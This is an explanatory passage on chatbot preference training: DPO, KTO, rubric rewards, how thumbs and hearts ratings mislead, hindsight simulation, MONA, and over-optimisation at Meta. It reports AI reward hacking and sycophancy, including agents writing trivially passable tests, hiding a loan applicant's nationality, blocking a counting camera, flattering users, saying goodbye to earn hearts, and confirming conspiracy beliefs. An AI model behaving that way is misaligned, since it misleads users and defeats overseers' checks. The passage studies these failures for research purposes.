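In the example with β = 1, the best policy gives the two replies probabilities of 0.595 and 0.405. These probabilities imply rewards of −0.295 and 0.705. They differ from the original rewards of 0 and 1, but the gap between them is still 1.

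DPO trains the chatbot on stored pairs of replies, without generating new ones. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest when the chatbot's implied rewards rank the rejected reply higher. In experiments, removing this weighting could make the chatbot's text degenerate. DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue in experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

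This simplicity has two drawbacks. The pairs come from an earlier model, so they represent the current policy's replies less and less well as training changes it. The loss also depends only on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one. If both become ten times less likely, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other replies that raters may never have seen.

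### Learning from single good or bad labels

DPO needs two replies to the same prompt, but thumbs ratings arrive one at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss for such unpaired labels. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO gives each labelled reply a value:

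value of a good reply = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))

value of a bad reply = λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

Here r is ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The reference point z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and the weights λ_D and λ_U (lambda) set how heavily good and bad labels count. Training raises the average value, so it pushes r above z for good replies and below z for bad ones.

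The reference point, z, discourages blunt changes to everything the model writes. If such a change makes good replies more likely, z rises along with r, and the gap between them doesn't grow. To make progress, the model has to change whatever distinguishes good replies from bad ones. Calculating z exactly would take too long, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts in a batch with replies to other prompts.

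The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so extreme examples have little effect. At β = 0.1, a reply labeled bad whose r has fallen 50 below z receives less than 3% of the maximum push. The same applies to a reply labeled good that the policy has made extremely unlikely. This protects the model from mistaken ratings, but it can also keep the model from learning a good reply that is merely hard to learn.

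To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs into single examples, labelling the preferred reply good and the rejected one bad. KTO did at least as well as DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. On GSM8K, the set of school math problems, a model trained with DPO scored 40.0% and one trained with KTO scored 53.5%. A model trained with KTO on only one reply from each pair, half the data, still scored 50.0%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were almost the same, 58.2% for DPO and 58.6% for KTO.

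KTO could also handle very unequal numbers of good and bad examples. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better than its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one. They generally recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. For tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving bad examples more weight.

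These results don't show that KTO would work as well on real thumbs ratings. A rejected reply may still be good, since a comparison records only which reply was preferred, not whether either was good or bad. The researchers call their own labelling naive. Using only one reply per prompt removes the pairing, but the label still comes from a comparison, and the data still doesn't reflect the fact that most users give no rating.

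"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when replies are labelled individually as good or bad and one label outnumbers the other, and DPO when the data consists of pairs with little noise or contradiction. It proves that DPO's best policy can favour a reply that only a minority prefers. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A but the starting model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, the best policy at β = 1 gives A only 27%. The argument for KTO is weaker than it sounds, because the paper proves only that a KTO update moves the policy towards the majority's choice, and DPO also does that here by raising A from 20% to 27%.

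Developers can use both kinds of label together. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model that handles text, images, video and sound, describes a training stage that combines DPO with a classifier loss on single replies. The good and bad labels there come from checking whether answers are correct, not from users.

### Preferences alongside checks and rubrics

Recent training recipes combine rewards based on human preferences with verifiable rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that a reward model can score almost any reply, but that the reason for a high score can be unclear.

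*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a smaller text model first on tasks with checkable answers, then on human preferences, and then on checkable tasks again. For the middle stage, NVIDIA used a *generative reward model*, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them. It rates each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. The helpfulness scores measure how good each reply is on its own, which a simple comparison can't do. NVIDIA trained the reward model with reinforcement learning too, subtracting reward for every point by which its scores differed from those in the training data, which included human preferences and artificial examples about safety.

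The chatbot writes 16 replies to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA instead arranged the replies in a circle and compared each with its two neighbours, which takes 16. A reply's basic reward is its average score from those two comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports going back to comparing all pairs to get a better signal.

The order of the training stages varies even within one company. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model trains on human feedback last, after checkable tasks and software engineering.

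*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a Chinese model of the same name, combines three kinds of reward for general conversation. It describes fixed rules as precise but limited to what a rule can express. Reward models that output a score directly are consistent, but the model being trained can learn to exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The training also includes replies by skilled human writers, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

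Many developers now use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which desirable features have positive weights, faults have negative weights, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. A rubric for a letter of condolence might give a weight of 3 to naming the person who died, 2 to offering specific help, and −1 to using a cliché. If avoiding clichés earns 1 point, a letter that names the person and avoids clichés but offers no help earns 4 of 6 points, a reward of 0.67. Unlike a comparison, a rubric can give two bad letters a reward of 0 each.

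*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping conventional reward models. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the chatbot's own network also works as a generative reward model, scoring replies using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. A network that grades its own replies may overlook errors it makes when writing them.

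Human comparisons can also be used to test the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge replies with them. Both earn a reward when the judge picks the reply that the preference data marks as better. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often document such methods only in part, so it is hard to tell how widely they use them.

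Designers who combine rewards have to decide how much each should count. *AutoRule* (2025) adds the share of rules that a reply follows to its score from a reward model, then subtracts a KL penalty. The rules can therefore change the total by at most 1. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a reply that three in four raters would prefer to another scores 1.10 higher than the other reply. The preferred reply could therefore break every rule and still get a higher total than one that follows them all.

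### Scoring one reply or a whole conversation

A game-playing agent learns to accept a low reward now if it leads to higher rewards later. Most preference training gives a chatbot no incentive to do this because the episode ends after a single reply, as Ouyang and colleagues describe for InstructGPT. NVIDIA's generative reward model uses the earlier conversation to score a reply, but not what the user does next.

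Suppose a user asks a chatbot an ambiguous question about a tax form. Raters would score a guess at the user's meaning 0.6 and a request for clarification 0.4. If the guess is wrong, the next reply scores 0.3 because the user has to start again, whereas the reply after a clarification scores 0.9. Over two replies, asking scores 1.3 and guessing wrong scores 0.9, but training on single replies favours the guess because it scores higher at first.

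This limitation comes from the choice of episode rather than the use of human preferences. The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, even though people had compared only short clips. But adding up the scores of a chatbot's replies would create a different problem. If most scores are positive, the chatbot can increase its total reward by prolonging the conversation, just as the corridor robot could by rolling back and forth.

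A single score at the end avoids this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes training a model on about 1,000 simulated banking tasks, such as unblocking a credit card or settling a dispute over an account. The model has to ask for missing information over several turns and use the bank's software. A program then compares the resulting database with the correct one. A clarifying question earns no reward by itself, but training makes such questions more common if they make the correct result more likely.

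The coding and search agents in *GLM-5* also learn from whole attempts. The algorithm compares several attempts at each task, much as GRPO does. Only text the model wrote affects the update, not the output of its tools. More than 10,000 of the training tasks come from real software projects.

These methods restore the long-run return for tasks with a result that a program can check. Many conversations, such as one about a bereavement, have no such result. Raters could compare entire conversations instead, and the Bradley-Terry formula would still apply, with the sum of each turn's rewards replacing the single score. But the training algorithm would have to work out which replies made one conversation better than the other. It would also need new conversations as the policy changed, because a stored conversation doesn't show how the user would have answered a different reply. Developers would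 have to get those answers from live users or a program that simulates users.

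## What a thumbs-up says about a reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for advice on requesting a pay rise, reads the reply and presses thumbs-up. A developer can interpret the thumbs-up as a reward that the chatbot should maximise, a message that the user wants similar replies, or a report that the advice worked. The last interpretation is doubtful here because the user hasn't spoken to the boss yet. Reinforcement learning uses the rating as a reward, whatever the user meant by it.

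### Teaching a virtual dog

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested what people mean when they reward and punish a learner. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a house across a square of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner, and the correct route went up two tiles, then right two tiles. The other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid. Participants responded to the dog's steps on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

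Suppose a teacher guides a dog to a house by giving +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. A dog that takes these scores as messages learns the route, but one that maximises reward can walk in circles instead. It walks up, up and right along the path (+3), down twice through the garden (−2), and left out of the garden to where it started (+1), gaining 2 points per lap. Reaching the house brings 4 points but ends the day, so the dog earns more by circling, like the bicycle that rode around its starting point. The teacher could prevent this by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing each step back as much as she rewarded the step forward.

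In the first experiment, 39 participants each judged 24 single steps by 24 different dogs. They also said which mixtures of rewards and punishments they thought a dog would prefer to getting neither. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that made at least one loop worth repeating. One such loop, the lap through the garden, earned the dog an average of +1.20. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while another sixteen rewarded the dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking, so it could earn praise by going back and forth. The results were similar when people could respond only with physical treatment, such as a tap or a rub, and when they could respond only with words.

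Participants reduced their rewards only slowly as a dog improved. After a dog walked the route perfectly for seven days in a row, they still gave it clearly positive feedback for the steps along the way. By then, the lap through the garden earned an average of +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

In the last set of experiments, 540 people taught real learning algorithms. Some of these maximised reward, for example by Q-learning. Others treated feedback as evidence about which route the teacher had in mind, using Bayes' rule:

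P(route | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | route) × P(route)

Suppose such a learner considers two routes equally likely to be correct, and expects a teacher to praise a correct step 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If the teacher praises a step that belongs only to the first route, the learner's estimate that this route is correct rises from 50% to 90%. If the teacher praises the step again, the estimate rises to about 99%. Further praise would barely change this estimate, so the learner has no reason to seek it.

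Participants taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they taught the full route much more successfully to the learners that used Bayes' rule. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise instead of entering the house. They could learn the task, because simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished wrong moves taught it to all of them. The human teachers did not reduce their rewards for steps along the way when a learner exploited those rewards. The results were similar when the learner on the screen was a child instead of a dog.

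If developers added up a coding assistant's thumbs ratings over a whole conversation, the assistant could exploit a similar loop by introducing a bug and then collecting a thumbs-up for fixing it.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO, was an early system that treated people's feedback as a reward. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the agent received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months, about 12 per user. That was enough for it to learn some users' preferences.

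TAMER, which Brad Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Because it doesn't add up future feedback, it has no incentive to go back for more praise. But it assumes that a given action in a given state always deserves the same feedback, regardless of how the learner usually behaves.

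MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that this assumption is wrong. They also had people train a virtual dog and varied how it behaved on its first two runs. On the third run, every dog took a detour that avoided the forbidden tiles but wasn't the shortest route. The table shows the average feedback for the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to +50.

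| The dog's first two runs | Feedback for the same step on the third run |
|---|---|
| Straight through the forbidden tiles | +9.8 |
| The same detour | −18.3 |
| The shortest allowed route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. Their feedback therefore resembled an advantage, which also compares an action with what the policy usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once the agent nearly always takes the best one.

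MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH, whose basic rule is

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the person's feedback. This is the REINFORCE rule with f in place of the reward minus the baseline, so the person's expectations do the work of the baseline. If the person gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change. This suits the way people teach, since they tend to give less feedback as a learner improves.

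The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer used a rapid series of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball. When the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off.

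For example, suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 10 for staying and 6 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying, averaged equally with the old estimate, lowers that prediction to 5.5, below the 6 for moving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes it more likely. The experiment comparing the two methods is only a demonstration, because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use COACH's strengths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

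If chatbot users behave like these trainers, a stored rating partly reflects what the user expected of the chatbot at the time. Someone used to programs that crash may give a thumbs-up to a clumsy program that works, while a year later someone used to good programs may give it a thumbs-down. Training the newer model on the old rating would make clumsy programs more likely. Old ratings would be misleading even for replies the current model still often writes.

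### Whether feedback is too noisy to learn from

A thumbs rating carries at most one bit of information, and if 90% of ratings are positive, it carries 0.47 bits on average. A thumbs-down under a long reply doesn't show whether the user objected to a fact, the tone or the length, whereas a follow-up message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" identifies the problem. Researchers have therefore tried to learn from what users write next, but they disagree about how useful these messages are.

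In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the feedback in every user message after the first in about 110 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. Feedback was very common. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained it. Most of the feedback was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request.

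Positive feedback was rare and sometimes misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised models for answering inappropriate requests. The researchers also found that simply promoting praised replies and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse. Some of the noise comes from errors in detecting feedback, since GPT-4o-mini was right only 55% of the time when it sorted messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither.

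Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of complaints. They took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which the user had complained, and used a stronger model to write two new replies to each original request. For one reply, they gave the model only the request. For the other, they also gave it the chatbot's earlier reply and the user's complaint. A chatbot trained to imitate the second kind of reply could learn, for example, to label the y-axis without being asked.

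When a reward model compared the two versions on LMSYS, the version that used the complaint won 19% of comparisons if the model was not given the complaint, and 48% if it was. Training on replies that used complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argued that the fault lies mainly in the evaluation. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a large model plant four kinds of errors, such as a reversed condition in a program, which made 2,000 flawed answers. The same model wrote simulated user feedback about each error. That model and a different, small model then revised the answers with and without the feedback. They repeated the test on 1,000 real exchanges that contained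 complaints. The table shows how often the revised answer fixed the problem.

| Source of the problem | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint | Small | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every row. But when another language model compared the large model's two revisions of each planted error, it preferred the one written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%. It called the rest ties.

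The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge should have preferred the successful revision every time. For planted errors, it chose that revision in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. For real complaints, it chose it in 34% and 54% of cases, respectively.

One explanation is that a model that can't find an error by itself also can't recognize a correct fix. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time if it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

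The results for planted errors are convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human checks of the fixes agreed well with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24. Those revisions were judged on whether they addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. The researchers also used only the complaints that a model judged relevant to everyone asking the same question, about 48% of the total. Some complaints don't identify an error in the first reply, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

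The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues' figures, 19% and 48%, show how much a verdict can depend on whether the judge sees the complaint. But their reward model rated the two versions about equally even when it saw the complaint, so biased evaluation does not explain the whole result. Repairing one reply after a complaint is also easier than training a model to get later replies right. Both studies concern written feedback, so evidence that users' words are useful doesn't apply to a thumbs-down without a comment.

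### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Even a user who rates every reply honestly may not know yet whether the advice was good. This matters in conversations that could disempower the user, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied in *Who's in Charge?*. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing messages to a partner that the user sends unchanged.

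Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The researchers checked how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared each group's share of thumbs-up with the share in the whole sample. The middle column covers conversations with a moderate or severe risk. The last column covers those with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

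| Type of disempowerment | Thumbs-up rate where there was a risk | Thumbs-up rate where it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed over | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal actions handed over | Above average | Well below average |

Users who had sent messages written by Claude sometimes later said things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Their ratings were low, as expected, since the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. Most users who had acted on false beliefs continued to believe them. A later rating can therefore correct an earlier one only if the user has noticed that something went wrong.

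The study doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering replies, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The ratings also covered whole conversations rather than single replies. However, the pattern was similar across subject areas, so subject area did not explain it.

Training does not necessarily amplify whatever users rate highly. The researchers tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so it neither discouraged the behaviour nor reinforced it much.

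### Rating a reply after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the reply's consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and the outcome. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

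Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth up to 1 point to the customer, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K, the customer expects to gain 1 point. If it tells the truth, the customer expects 0, so the lie gets the higher rating when the reply is rated at once. After a simulated purchase, the lie is worth −1 and the truth 0, so the truth gets the higher rating. The simulator takes the television's features from its own information, which may be wrong but which the chatbot's claims can't change.

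The researchers trained models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice). A Llama model with 70 billion weights simulated both the customer and the evaluator. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the simulated customers fell.

The researchers then tested two versions of a smaller Llama model with 200 people in the shopping task. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought something next learned whether it met their needs, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

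| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings correlated significantly with real benefit for the second chatbot but not for the first. A company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good.

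The method suits cases where a simulator can work out the result of a decision, such as whether the television someone buys has 8K resolution. The effects of a message to an estranged brother are harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues say that long chains of cause and effect need a more adaptive kind of simulation. A language model also gave all the training feedback, so the study doesn't establish how human evaluators would respond to simulated outcomes.

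### Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

Rewarding real outcomes brings a different risk when an agent takes many steps, because an early step can corrupt how a later one is scored. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns one reward if the tests are correct and another if the program passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it had not written.

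MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each step, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent receives nothing at this step for rewards that arrive later, as if γ were 0. The overseer may use any method to predict the consequences, including long research, but must not base the approval on what happened after the agent acted.

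Suppose an agent earns 1 point for writing correct tests, whether easy or thorough, and another point if the program then passes them. The program always passes the easy tests but passes the thorough ones only 60% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the expected return is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the point for passing doesn't count towards the first step, writing the tests. If the overseer gives 0.2 points of approval for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, the totals for that step are 1.2 and 1.8, so the agent learns to write thorough tests.

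In the researchers' experiments, MONA agents avoided this hack and two others: hiding an applicant's nationality in the notes for a loan decision, and blocking a camera that counted the agent's successes. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, because a step that only prepares for one gets no extra reward unless it looks useful in its own right.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because the user will like the reply. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about how useful a step is. It may also perform worse, because it won't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would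 probably not have approved it. The researchers intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

A developer could probably combine RLHS and MONA by using a simulation to decide how much approval a step deserves. RLHS adds outcomes to the feedback and MONA removes them, but the outcomes in RLHS are simulated, and MONA allows an overseer to predict consequences.

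Training on thumbs ratings of single replies has the same short horizon as MONA, but it lacks MONA's far-sighted approval because users often rate a reply before finding out whether its advice was good.

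## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

To train a chatbot on hearts or thumbs, a company builds a reward model that predicts users' reactions, and the chatbot learns to write replies with higher predicted scores. At first, the predicted score and the real quality of the replies usually rise together. With more training, the chatbot writes more replies that the reward model overrates, so quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

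Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and a reward model score of 0. Another 9.9% are excellent, with a quality and score of 1. The remaining 0.1% are flattering but wrong, with a quality of −1 but a score of 2. The table applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, where a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

| β | Flattering replies | Average score | Average quality |
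|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Moderate training helps because it mainly makes the excellent replies more likely. When β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the score more than doubles but the quality falls by about a third.

*Sycophancy* means telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or in their interests. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since a user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that the chatbot should have corrected or qualified.

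### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a reward. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts predicted slightly better whether new users stayed. If the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

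Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers trained a classifier called P[Love] to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, using a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it but pressed nothing. The researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the data to 10% so that the classifier had enough positive examples. This multiplied the odds of a heart in the data by about 111, which makes the predicted probabilities too high but should hardly affect which of two replies scores higher.

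P[Love] predicted users' real behaviour well. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, and used P[Love] to score their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often live users gave hearts.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For all three, they put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on a safety reward, and varied only the weight on P[Love]. In an *A/B test*, which assigns users to different versions at random, each version answered at least a million prompts.

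| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The moderate version gained about 10 hearts per 100,000 replies, with a margin of error from 1 to 19.

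Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the score is learned from comparisons and has no fixed zero point. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the drop in score were the same for every reply, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

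Farewells were rewarded because users often gave a heart to close a conversation that had gone well. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The good conversation had led to both the farewell and the heart, but P[Love] learned only that the two went together, so a chatbot could earn reward by saying goodbye whether or not it had helped. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. In another example, the reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

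The word "bye" can account for only a small part of the gain. The aggressive version used it in about 2% more replies. Even if each of those replies was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after the chatbot had trained on it. Its average predictions rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and the real gains were close enough to these figures that chance could explain the differences. The main problem was therefore the use of hearts as the target, because a heart measures only part of what makes a reply good. P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.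 Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

They suggest combining the rewards differently in future. In a weighted sum, a higher chance of earning a heart can make up for a reply being less helpful. If P[Love] counted only for replies that were helpful enough, a pointless goodbye would gain nothing from it, but a farewell at the natural end of a conversation still could.

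### Why another team at Meta relied on annotators

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted the model to make people chat more. They released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. One measure, how much active users chatted, rose by up to 19.4%.

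The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It relied more on the annotators because it could control the quality of their data, whereas users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

Annotators' judgements were noisy too. When three people judged the same pairs of replies, one type of reward model improved from 66.8% to about 71% accuracy on the pairs where all three agreed. On labels from one randomly chosen annotator, its accuracy barely rose from 59%. A company can ask several annotators to judge the same reply, whereas a private chat normally has only one user to rate it.

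Nie and colleagues identified four biases in users' reactions that made them unsuitable as a direct reward:

- *Delayed feedback.* Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore preferred long answers to questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible.
- *Ending bias.* Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. As with the hearts, the model learned to value the pleasantries.
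- *Uneven ratios.* The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict many ratings just by recognising the type of conversation, without learning which of two replies is better.
- *Confounding context.* The reward model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed. Someone who has thanked the chatbot twice is likely to approve of the next reply too, even if it is mediocre.

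Relying on annotators did not prevent over-optimisation. On conversations from live use, the reward model rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations collected inside the company, the figure was 43.7%. In the A/B test, the share of people who chatted hardly changed, and those who did chatted 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

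The team concluded that the new version had learned to exploit the reward model on one kind of conversation. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning and aims for about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

Correcting the reward model alone would not have solved the emoji problem. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team therefore cleans the training prompts as well.

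It kept two of the user signals, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues, to help select training examples. In this method, called *rejection sampling*, existing models write several replies to a prompt, and the highest-scoring reply is added to the fine-tuning data if its score is high enough. Nie and colleagues say this prevents over-optimisation, and a simple calculation suggests why. If 1% of a model's replies are empty flattery, the best of eight replies is flattery at most 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time, however highly the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning can keep raising that share until nearly every reply is flattery. But the limit holds only for a single round. Han and colleagues chose the best of four replies, then updated the chatbot and repeated the process for about 10,000 steps.

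### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

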